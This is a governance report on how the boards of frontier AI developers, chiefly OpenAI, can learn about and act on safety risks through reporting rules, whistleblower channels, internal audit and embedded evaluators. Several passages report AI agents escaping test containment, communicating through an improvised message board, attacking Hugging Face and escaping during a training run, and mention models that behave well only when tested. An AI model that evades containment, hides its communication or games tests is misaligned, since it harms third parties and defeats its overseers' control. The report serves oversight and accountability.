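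They also assume that the board cannot punish a chief executive for staying silent. Directors may not know what to ask for, and a chief executive who reports nothing may have nothing to report. The assumption is reasonable for an engineer's unease or an early sign of trouble like the suspicious activity at OpenAI on June 27. It is much less reasonable for the result of a test that the board ordered by name. A strict board can insist on scheduled reports, but it may lose some informal warnings that a chief executive would share with friends.

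A friendly board will not necessarily hear more about safety either. If directors know little about AI, their advice on safeguards is worth little, so *v* − *r* is close to zero, and a chief executive who values control has nothing to gain by confiding in them. The same directors might hear plenty about financing or sales, where their advice is useful.

Adams and Ferreira also consider companies with two boards, as in Germany, where one advises and the other only monitors. The chief executive can safely confide in the advisers if they do not pass on what they hear, and the monitors can be fully independent. OpenAI's two boards overlapped too much after the 2025 restructuring to separate these roles, because when Altman told the company's directors something, he was also telling most of the people who monitor those directors.

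Evidence from real companies does not settle how much information a board loses by being independent. Adams and Ferreira concede that it would be hard to test how much managers tell their boards. Measurement is also difficult because, as Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach note in a survey of research on boards, a board's membership and its actions influence each other. For example, a company in trouble may appoint more independent directors, and a simple comparison could then make independence look harmful.

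### Putting the burden of proof on management

A board can refuse to approve a release until management shows that it is safe enough. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case where one of the possible projects would harm the principal (here, the board) and the agent (management) can provide information the principal can verify. An uninformed principal should then approve only after the agent has ruled out the harmful project. For an AI developer, this case is closer to typical than exceptional.

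One objection is that no chief executive would believe a board's threat to refuse every release that has not been shown to be safe. Refusals would cost the company revenue and put it behind competitors, so directors might give in after one or two. A chief executive who expects this can ignore the board's demand for evidence.

Whether the objection holds depends on *L*. Refusing is worth 0 to the directors. If *L* is 60, approving without a test has an expected value of −2.05, so they do better by refusing and the threat is believable. If *L* is 15, approving without a test is worth 0.20, so the board would rather give in, and the chief executive knows it. The size of *L* depends on whose losses the directors count. If they consider only damage to the company, it may be small. OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission on safety issues, which should make their refusals more believable,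 provided they follow the rule.

Even at 15, the board can ask for the test instead of approving blindly or refusing permanently. Approving only after an honest pass is worth 0.705, about 0.5 more than approving blindly, so the demand makes sense unless the test and the delay reduce the payoff by about half the value of a safe release. Management can end the delay by producing the evidence, and a safe AI model would pass the test nine times out of ten. Management would normally be better off running the test than having no release.

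If the chief executive still refused, the board would lose 0.20 once by holding out, but gain about 0.5 on every later release that came with a test result. Aghion and Tirole sketch a similar strategy, in which a superior who faces many decisions becomes known for overruling subordinates only when a proposal would do real harm. A board that insisted on proof for every minor update would use up its own time and management's patience, so it would do better to demand proof only where *L* is large.

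The burden of proof also affects whether management looks for bad news. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) analyses a company that tests its product and a regulator with a higher safety standard. If the regulator is inclined to keep the product on the market and sees every result, a company with a much lower standard may stop testing early, because more tests could turn up evidence that would persuade the regulator, but not the company, to withdraw the product. Private testing can then leave both better off, because the company will keep testing and will report any danger that is serious even by its own standard. When their standards are close, private testing only hurts the regulator.

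Full disclosure can therefore discourage testing when approval is the default. But Herresthal finds that if the regulator starts out inclined to refuse, the company keeps testing even when it must disclose the results, since it has no approval to lose. By the same reasoning, a board should be able to require both proof of safety and full disclosure without discouraging testing. However, Herresthal assumes that tests are free. Real tests take time and money, and management would have reason to choose the easiest ones, so the board should have someone independent choose the tests.

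Refusing a release does not always make the company safe, because the AI model may already be running inside it, as OpenAI's agents were when they attacked Hugging Face. The burden of proof would also have to cover earlier decisions, including restarts after a warning. Under that rule, the people who wanted to resume testing on July 7 would first have had to show that they understood the July 4 crash and that the agents could no longer escape.

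Convincing evidence may also not exist. If *L* were 1,000 in the example, one passed test would justify release only if the test caught more than 98% of unsafe AI models. No developer can measure a detection rate that precisely for a kind of harm that has never happened. Directors who demand such proof must either accept a known gap in the evidence or forbid the release.

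## How safety information reaches the board, and how it fails to

A board can demand proof before it approves a release because someone has to ask for that approval. But no one needs the board's approval to learn that a test went wrong, so directors hear about it only if someone tells them.

A safety warning usually passes through several people before it reaches the board. An engineer has to recognise a result as serious and report it, a manager has to pass it on, and the chief executive has to think it worth the directors' time. The warning then needs a place on the agenda and an accurate description in the board papers, which directors read before a meeting.

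### How a warning gets lost

Most alarms at a large technology company probably turn out to be harmless, so an engineer on duty may treat a serious one as routine. A manager may want to fix the problem before reporting it, by which time the report sounds like good news. The chief executive has further reasons to wait, because an alarming report could delay a release or weaken the directors' confidence in the company's leadership. Karnofsky notes that employees, especially the chief executive, do much of the agenda-setting for a board. A chief executive can therefore disclose a problem but schedule only five minutes for it, after a long discussion of the budget.

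A warning can also lose its alarming details as it is summarised for the board. For example, an engineer might write: "The agent got onto the internet twice during the test and we don't know how." The manager, who has ten such notes to summarise, writes that the team is investigating two containment failures. An executive's monthly report then lists containment improvements as under way, and the board papers rate security as amber. Each writer could defend their wording, but the directors never learn that an agent got onto the internet or that nobody can explain how.

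Suppose, for illustration, that a warning has a hypothetical 80% chance of surviving each of the five steps, and that the steps are independent. It then reaches the board intact in 0.8⁵ of cases, or about 33%. Making one step perfect raises this only to 41%. If instead engineers who recognise a serious problem also tell a director directly half of the time, the board hears of 56% of serious problems, because the direct route skips four of the five steps.

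The direct route can't help with problems that no engineer recognises as serious. If a rule required a report after every event of a certain kind, regardless of the engineer's opinion, the figure would rise to 70%. A board therefore needs both a way for worried employees to reach it and some reports that don't depend on anyone raising a concern.

### Channels that bypass the chief executive

#### A head of safety who reports to the board

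A developer's head of safety usually reports to the chief executive or to someone who does. A board can change this by reserving the right to appoint the head of safety, set their pay and dismiss them, and by meeting them regularly without the chief executive. The right to dismiss matters most, because a head of safety whom the chief executive can dismiss risks their job each time they complain about the chief executive.

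But this channel depends heavily on one person. A head of safety may be reluctant to report their own department's mistakes. They also learn most of what they know from their staff, so the information still passes through the first two steps of the route.

#### A director who talks to staff

Employees know much that directors don't, but Karnofsky finds that staff often see directors as unapproachable and tell them little. He has seen boards improve communication somewhat by appointing a staff liaison, a director whose job includes talking to employees often, offering confidentiality when they want it and building trust. Regular office hours and appearances at company events help.

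A single director at a frontier developer could not get to know every employee, and would do better to concentrate on those who run dangerous tests and respond to alarms. But Karnofsky has found that staff often hold back when a director interviews them about the chief executive, even when promised anonymity.

Chief executives may object that a liaison will mostly hear from people with grievances, and that a director with no technical background cannot tell which complaints are sound. These concerns are fair, but the liaison does not have to decide who is right. Without identifying the employee, the board can put the complaint to management, ask for a written answer with evidence, and show that answer to someone who understands the subject. A weak complaint is unlikely to do harm if directors treat it as a question for management, not an instruction.

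#### Closed sessions

Directors also need to talk to each other without the chief executive listening. Altman, Dario Amodei and Musk all sit on their companies' boards, so in an ordinary meeting a director has to voice any doubts about the chief executive in front of him.

Karnofsky recommends scheduling closed sessions and holding them every time. If the chair asks whether anyone wants one, a director who says yes signals that they have a complaint. A closed session lets directors discover that several of them have noticed the same thing, though it brings in no new information from staff. It works best straight after a private meeting with the head of safety, while directors can still compare what they just heard with what the chief executive told them.

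#### Mandatory incident reports

A board can list the events that employees must report to it and set a deadline for reporting them. The list might include an AI system accessing a network it should not, or staff restarting a test after a failure they cannot explain. Employees would send the report to the safety committee and to executives at the same time, so nobody could hold it back until it looked better.

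California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) already requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them. These reports go to the state, so directors who want copies should ask for them. The act defines critical safety incidents narrowly, but a board's own list of reportable incidents can be much broader, because the board does not have to decide whether anyone broke the law.

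#### Whistleblower protection

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also creates a channel to directors for employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A large developer must give these employees an anonymous way to report internally that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the act. At least once a quarter, the company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone the employee accuses of wrongdoing, and the chief executive has no right to withhold them.

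The act also forbids developers from retaliating against these employees for reporting such concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

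The protection has gaps. A catastrophic risk under the act is roughly one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An engineer who sees an agent break the rules of a test may not think this qualifies. Anonymity is also hard to keep if only a few people saw the result. The act's list of protected recipients does not include journalists or outside evaluators, who may be the people an employee trusts most.

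### What OpenAI's board heard before November 2023

The fullest public record of what a frontier developer's directors did and did not hear is about OpenAI. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, and former directors and executives testified under oath about the period before the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Several of them had fallen out with Altman, and Musk owns a competitor, so their accounts need checking against each other.

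Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said in a 2024 podcast interview that he had not told the board that OpenAI was about to release ChatGPT in November 2022, and that she and other directors learned of it on Twitter, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024). Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, which is a reason for caution, but Toner had made much the same claim two years earlier.

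Management may sincerely have thought ChatGPT was too minor to mention to the board. OpenAI offered it as a free research preview, and its model was closely related to ones that developers could already use. Few people expected it to become one of the most popular products in the world. If the chief executive decides case by case what is important enough to mention, the board will not hear about whatever the chief executive underestimates. A rule requiring management to tell directors about every public release beforehand would have covered ChatGPT.

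Toner also said that Altman had not told the board that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, which invests in young companies. His ownership is not in doubt, because OpenAI ended it in April 2024, but the claim that he kept it from the directors rests on her account. The fund had little to do with the safety of any AI model, but it bears on safety oversight because directors who learn late about a chief executive's outside interests have reason to wonder what else they have not been told.

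The claim about GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI announced in November 2023, concerns safety more directly but has weaker support. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofits. Molo contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer did not know the facts and answered assuming Molo could prove them. He said that a board should not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

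Schizer's exchange with Molo points to a check that directors could have made without technical knowledge. They could have asked the people responsible for reviews whether the model required one and whether they had done it. Directors can easily verify a chief executive's word on this point if they have someone else to ask. The exchange does not establish that OpenAI skipped a required review, or that anyone told the directors so before the release.

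Before November 2023, the board seems to have had few such people. Toner described the chief executive as a board's "main source of information about the company". Tasha McCauley, another director who voted to dismiss Altman, testified, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." She said the board's reasons for dismissing him included lies, resistance to oversight and concerns from OpenAI's senior leaders.

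Those concerns reached the directors because individual executives approached them, though Toner said that many had been afraid to do so. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, compiled a list of 20 occasions on which he believed Altman had misled executives. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite. But she wanted him to stay, and pressed the directors for a fuller explanation when they dismissed him.

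Some of the alleged deception concerned the board itself. Transformer cites reporting that Altman led one director to believe, falsely, that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. If that happened, the directors could easily have exposed it in a closed session, because McCauley could have said what she thought.

Altman defended his honesty at the trial, saying "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Two directors who joined after his return, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, had replied to Toner and McCauley in 2024 by citing a review by the law firm WilmerHale. They said the firm had rejected the idea that a safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman.

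Their reply answers a different question from the one Toner raised. Altman could have kept the board poorly informed even if no particular safety problem required his removal. The review was also limited as a way of learning the truth, because employees who still worked for Altman had good reason to say nothing. Transformer, citing the Washington Post, notes that they had no confidential way to share information with the investigators.

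Management did report some bad news. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum and took details about OpenAI's technology. Jackson (2024) reports in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* that executives told the board and the whole staff that April, but not the public or the police. Hiding the breach from the directors would have been difficult and pointless once every employee knew, so the episode is only modest evidence of candour.

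Later in 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, also gave some directors a memo with a more alarming interpretation of the breach. In the memo, titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", he argued that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He has since said that OpenAI dismissed him after he took his security concerns to the board. OpenAI denied this and disputed his description of its security, and other reports at the time attributed the dismissal to alleged leaking. Whichever account is right, colleagues who heard his version might have concluded that writing to directors was dangerous.

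### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Altman's candour was the main issue in 2023. In summer 2026 the warnings seem to have stopped much lower in the company.

Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that agents OpenAI was testing had reached the internet by May 26, though they were not supposed to, and that an internal team noticed. The team also saw an agent using an improvised message board, according to Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*. A month later, on June 27, there was an alarm, but responders judged it no reason to stop the tests. The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to 13. OpenAI realised only several days later that its own agents were responsible, and began discussing the attack with Hugging Face around July 20, according to Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI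 for ‘radical transparency’*, which cites Reuters.

OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, but stresses that it is judging with hindsight. Neither Sabin nor Metz and Stone report that anyone told Altman, the directors or the safety committee about the events of May and June before the attack, or that anyone deliberately kept information from the board. Management could not have told directors that OpenAI's agents were behind the attack until it knew this itself, but people in the company had known since May that agents were escaping.

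The channels for worried employees might have made little difference here. Nothing public suggests that the staff on duty on June 27 wanted to warn a director and could not. They looked at the evidence and misjudged it. SB 53's quarterly reports might also have come too late, because only 46 days separated May 26 from the start of the attack. A rule requiring staff to report certain incidents to the board would have had a better chance. An agent reaching the internet without permission is easy to define in advance as such an incident, and a director can ask why the tests are still running without knowing how the agent escaped.

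In November 2026 Reuters reported, citing five people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI employees had been raising broader security concerns with top executives and directors since before ChatGPT's release. NDTV carried the article as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. Some employees came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. Three people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments where researchers test new models. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and now reviews those tools regularly.

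The complaint about test environments matters because agents later escaped from one, but Reuters does not say that anyone took that complaint to the directors. The only approach to the board that Reuters dates, even by year, is Aschenbrenner's memo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever all left the board after Altman returned in November 2023, so the board may have lost anything employees had told them in confidence. To keep track of warnings when directors leave, a board needs to record them, along with what management promised to do and by when. Otherwise new directors may not know that a complaint has been raised before.

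The number of incidents is also in dispute. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's operating company and the OpenAI Foundation. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping. The state also alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Those incidents were not necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. OpenAI says it has been transparent and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer has found.

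If California's figures are right, a director who relied on the company's public statements would have known of about a third of the incidents. Neither CBS News nor IBTimes UK reports how many of them the directors knew about. A director could check by asking management for the complete list it gave the investigators. The objection that mandatory reports would swamp the board does not hold at this volume, since a safety committee could read 80 short reports.

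Even a well-informed board cannot intervene during an incident. California alleges that on September 20 another agent escaped during a training run, that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, and that the run continued for two more hours before people intervened. Directors could not have learned of this in time to act, but they could find out afterwards who had the authority to stop the run and why people took so long to intervene.

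### Changes among OpenAI's safety staff

Information about risks also depends on who is responsible for gathering it. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*).

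Constantin notes that both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for different risks. They disagree about whether this amounts to disbanding the team. The work had begun to spread across teams earlier. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that the head of Preparedness stepped down in 2025 without a public announcement. A spokesperson said that several teams now shared the work, overseen by an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group. His predecessor had also left the post without an announcement.

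Specialists in separate teams may know their subjects better, but someone still has to notice when a weakness in one area makes another more dangerous. OpenAI says that person is Jain. Its reply did not cover whether she can take her conclusions to the directors without going through Altman, which is what matters for the board. Constantin's article does not indicate whether or when management told the board or its safety committee about the change.

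A few weeks later OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on October 1, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

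The three gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak said the company objected to how he communicated with METR, which he described as his job. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI thought he spoke too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked.

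OpenAI replied on October 9 that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a more serious breach of trust than their public letter described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was about to sign contracts with outside safety assessors. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals were justified. An employee can raise valid concerns and also break confidentiality rules, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome.

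The three former employees wrote that their dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak. This could be true even if OpenAI had good reasons for dismissing them. Staff who do not know why their colleagues were dismissed cannot be sure which conversations are safe, and the cautious ones may stop talking to outside evaluators. OpenAI has an interest in keeping personnel matters private, but that privacy makes the fear harder to dispel.

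OpenAI's directors heard from the three, though perhaps only after the firings. The letter, published on October 8, appealed to board members and the Safety and Security Committee, among others, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. KJZZ describes the recipients more loosely as OpenAI's safety leadership. Neither outlet reports whether management consulted any director before dismissing two people who had investigated the company's most serious known incident.

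SB 53 may offer the three dismissed employees limited help. If their jobs fell within the act and they had raised a qualifying danger with a manager, OpenAI could not lawfully dismiss them for doing so. The act does not list outside evaluators such as METR among the protected recipients. In either case, the board does not have to wait for a court. A committee of independent directors could read the investigation file in confidence, interview the three and the executives who dismissed them, and tell staff whether the evidence supported the stated reasons. It could also require its own approval before management dismisses anyone who is investigating a safety incident.

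## Audit of safety controls and reports to the board

An internal audit team tests whether a company's controls work and reports to the board. A control is any step meant to prevent or catch a failure, such as a rule that two people must approve a restart, or an alarm that sounds when an AI agent reaches the internet. The auditors work for the company but are independent of management. They look for problems whether or not anyone has complained, so the board doesn't have to rely only on employees who notice a problem and are willing to report it.

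### How an internal audit works

The head of internal audit, often called the chief audit executive, ranks the company's risks and proposes which controls to test, usually over the next 12 months. The board approves or changes this plan. A chief executive who could remove items from the plan could keep auditors from examining an embarrassing subject, so directors should ask whether management wanted anything removed.

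The auditors then check whether each control would work if everyone followed it, and whether people do follow it. A rule that lets engineers approve their own restarts fails the first test. To find out whether people follow a control, auditors read records, interview staff and sometimes try to get past it themselves.

Auditors report their findings to a board committee, usually the audit committee. Management answers each finding with a fix, a deadline and the name of the person responsible. If management thinks a fix costs too much, the committee decides whether the company can accept the risk. After the deadline, the auditors test the control again, because otherwise the board would have only management's word that the problem was fixed.

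An internal auditor would check whether an AI developer ran the model evaluations it had promised, whether they were reliable, and whether anyone acted on the results. The evaluations themselves test what a model can do, for instance whether it can break into a computer network. In a financial audit, by contrast, an accounting firm checks whether a company's financial statements follow a recognised accounting standard, as *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) explains.

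AI researchers often call any audit that a company carries out on itself an "internal audit". Schuett uses the term more narrowly, for a team that is organisationally independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, so it does not cover engineers who check their own AI model.

### The case for internal audit at AI developers

Because boards depend on executives for information, Schuett proposes the Three Lines Model, which banks and most listed companies already use. The people who build and sell products form the first line and are responsible for the risks they create. Specialists in areas such as security and compliance form the second line, which supports and challenges the first. Internal audit is the third line and takes no part in the work of the other two.

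Under this model, a chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the chief audit executive tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's methods. OpenAI's safety teams would probably count as the second line. These teams can report honestly but still rely on a poor test, and they are not well placed to notice the problem.

Schuett gives several reasons why a developer's evaluations might mislead. The company may not test for some dangerous capabilities, and laboratory results may not predict how an AI model behaves in use. The people who test a model during training are often those who built it and want it released. A model that could recognise tests might behave well only during them. Internal auditors could examine how the company chose its tests, sit in on discussions of the results and challenge hopeful interpretations.

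Auditors could check whether the company follows its own safety framework. Leading developers have promised to pause development or deployment if their safeguards are inadequate, but a pause would be extremely expensive, so the people who assess the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate. Internal audit could also give whistleblowers someone outside management to approach.

The studies that Schuett cites associate internal audit with better financial performance, stronger controls and less fraud. They are about internal audit in general, not AI safety, and the association may exist because well-run companies are more likely to pay for good auditors. Schuett says only that it is hard to tell what an internal audit team would have changed in OpenAI's 2023 crisis.

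Schuett acknowledges three limits. Internal audit slows work down, senior management can capture it, and its value depends on whether the auditors can spot bad practice. Capture seems the most serious for a board that wants to hold a chief executive to account. To guard against it, the board should control the appointment, pay and dismissal of the head of internal audit, as it should for a head of safety. Finding people with the right skills is harder, and an auditor who doesn't understand a test may only confirm that somebody signed the form.

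### Choosing what to audit, who does it and how often

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out the design choices for such a function. The first is what to audit, which can be the AI model, the systems around it or the way people make decisions about it. The table summarises the paper's comparison.

| Level of audit | What auditors examine | How fast findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
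|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous capabilities, reliability of tests and filters | Fast | High | High |
| System | Access controls, monitoring, protection against theft, incident response | Moderately fast | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who decides, who can overrule them, when staff must alert someone senior | Slowly | Low | Low |
| All levels together | All of the above | Slowly | High | Medium |

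Gomez and colleagues warn against relying on a governance audit alone, though a board in a hurry might choose one because it is inexpensive and its findings last. They give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that hackers breached in 2017. An auditor who read only Equifax's policies might have judged it favorably, because it had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, but it had left known weaknesses unrepaired.

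A model audit has the opposite gap. It might have shown OpenAI's directors that the company's agents were skilled hackers, but OpenAI was already running the tests to measure that. The directors needed to know whether the confinement held and whether anyone would stop the tests if it didn't. A system audit would check the confinement. According to Gomez and colleagues, this kind of audit draws largely on established computer security methods and needs fewer AI specialists. A board could therefore commission the most relevant audit without waiting for scarce experts.

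The company must then decide whether to employ the auditors, hire an outside firm or do both. Employees know the company and can examine secret material without taking it off the premises, but outsiders may feel that the company is assessing itself. Engineers who move into audit may also have to check controls they designed, unless the company makes them wait before auditing their old team. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it knows less about the company, needs access to sensitive data and may also be selling the company consultancy.

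Gomez and colleagues favour a shared arrangement, in which the company employs a chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. They rate it best or joint best on independence, expertise and cost, and behind an in-house team only on protecting sensitive information. The ratings are their own judgements, and they add that sharing the work makes it harder to coordinate. A company can change its arrangement later, as the British bank Monzo did. It began in 2018 with fully outsourced internal audit and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

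Shared work can also hide how little evidence outside reviewers saw. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its AI models might commit sabotage, it relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and did not directly inspect most of the sensitive evidence behind them. This can be a sensible way to protect secrets, but directors should know whether an outside reviewer examined the evidence or relied on the company's account.

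Professional guidance suggests auditing high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk ones every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so a company could release three between annual audits. They recommend annual audits for governance and stable systems, more frequent ones for the areas of highest risk, and quick unscheduled reviews after a surprise.

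Even a quick review takes six to eight weeks. If OpenAI had opened one on May 26, after its agents had reached the internet, the review would have ended no earlier than July 7, the day testing resumed. An eight-week review would have ended on July 21, after the attack on Hugging Face. Auditors should therefore send the committee an interim warning as soon as they confirm that a control has failed. Software can also audit some controls continuously, for example by flagging every test that starts without an approval on file, but it is expensive to set up and someone has to check it too.

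Finally, the board has to decide what the auditors may see. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence: policies and organisation charts, internal reports and control designs, interviews and incident records, and technical material such as logs and code. Auditors who see only the policies can say what should happen, but they need incident records and logs to find out what did happen, and these are more dangerous if they leak. A company can reduce the danger by giving different auditors different levels of access, letting them read material only in a secure room, or limiting how long they have it.

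### An audit of a release gate

A release gate is a check that keeps an AI model from going to users until named people confirm that it has passed the required tests and that its safeguards are ready. For example, if a developer has 12 major releases a year and 108 smaller ones, such as updates to existing models, the auditors might examine all the major releases and a random sample of 25 smaller ones.

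If ten of the 108 smaller releases had a serious fault in their records, the sample would have about a 94% chance of including at least one of them. If only one did, the chance would be 23%. Because random sampling can easily miss a rare fault, the auditors do not rely on it for the releases that could do most harm.

For each release they collect the log of every test, the report that the approvers read, the signed approval and a record of the version that went online. Before opening the files, they agree with the committee that any of the following counts as a failure:

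- the approvers signed before the final test results existed
- the tests covered a different version from the one the company released
- the approvers' report left out a test run that appears in the log
- the person who approved the release had no authority to do so under the safety framework
- a safeguard that the approval depended on was switched off at launch.

A mistyped date goes to management to correct and does not trouble the directors.

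A release that skipped the required review may have no such file, so the auditors also start from a list of the AI models running on the company's servers and look for each one's approval. They can include models that only employees use and tests that staff restarted after an alarm. This check might have settled the disputed claim that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a required review.

The committee then reads a page like this. Two of the 12 major releases relied on tests of an earlier version. Both times, engineers had changed the AI model after testing to make it faster, and the head of product approved the release without a new test. None of the 25 smaller releases failed. Staff were using one AI model that had not been approved. By March 31, the head of engineering will make the release software block any version without matching test results, and in April the auditors will test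 the block by trying to release an untested version. A second page lists older fixes that are overdue.

A director could then ask why nobody repeated the tests, or when the chief executive found out. The director can also be fairly confident that fewer than ten of the smaller releases had a serious fault, but cannot be confident that none did. The director cannot tell from the page whether the tests would catch a dangerous AI model. To find out, the committee would need an audit of the tests themselves.

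### What developers have promised

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many leading developers have signed, already requires something close to this kind of audit. Gomez and colleagues write that, under Commitment 8, a company must decide and document who is responsible for assessing whether it manages systemic risks adequately, and the results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The company can use employees or outsiders for this work, so a signatory does not necessarily need an internal audit team.

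The main commitment in the United States is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and one executive each from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The heads of Microsoft and the chip company AMD attended but did not sign.

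Each company promised four layers of checking:

1. controls that monitor what its AI models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems
2. an internal team to make sure that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls
4. an independent committee of the board to oversee the work, receive the reports and ensure that problems are fixed.

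Internal auditors could do much of the second layer's work, but the accord does not require the team doing that work to be independent of management. The team may also have to get problems fixed, which auditors normally avoid because they would later be judging their own repairs. The fourth layer matters most for holding a chief executive to account, because reports from inside and outside the company are supposed to reach directors who do not work for the company.

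The accord carries no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps worse relations with the White House.

After a meeting on December 3, the White House said the signatories had agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. They would "aim" to have the board committee meet by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If a company follows this order, management may well choose the auditor before the committee has met. The committee could still insist on approving the contract or replacing an auditor it did not trust.

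The auditor's task also seems to have shifted. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether controls "are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Under the December statement, the auditor is to "monitor model safety". That could mean little more than testing AI models, which would not reveal that a manager had overridden the release gate.

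CNA names no auditor and no committee for any of the six companies. OpenAI has gone some way towards naming both. It has announced four outside assessors and already has a Safety and Security Committee, though this belongs to the nonprofit's board and not the company's. At SpaceX, which now owns xAI, Musk can replace most of the directors who would sit on an independent committee. Its members could read an auditor's report and question him about it, but would have to consider whether he would let them stay.

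### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators have usually worked remotely, with temporary access to a developer's AI model. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months, with access to internal records and staff. Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to admit such evaluators with access like an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic has since let METR study how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR's November report alarmed some people in the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This suggests that outside evaluators can publish findings a company might find awkward.

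On September 22, OpenAI set out its own terms for outside safety assessors, with four areas to test and seven principles to follow. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense if a report would show hackers how to get in, but that is no reason to keep the finding from directors in the meantime.

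On November 16 the company announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks and conditions differ considerably:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months. They will look for signs that OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them.
- METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for bad behaviour that the company's own tests missed. It also expects to test OpenAI's monitoring.
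- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's tests detect problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, will help OpenAI's researchers find faults during training. They are also the main audience for its findings.

Goodfire's work looks more like consultancy than audit. Mowshowitz makes the same comparison in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. He thinks all four are good choices and welcomes the programme, but says it falls short of Altman's promise.

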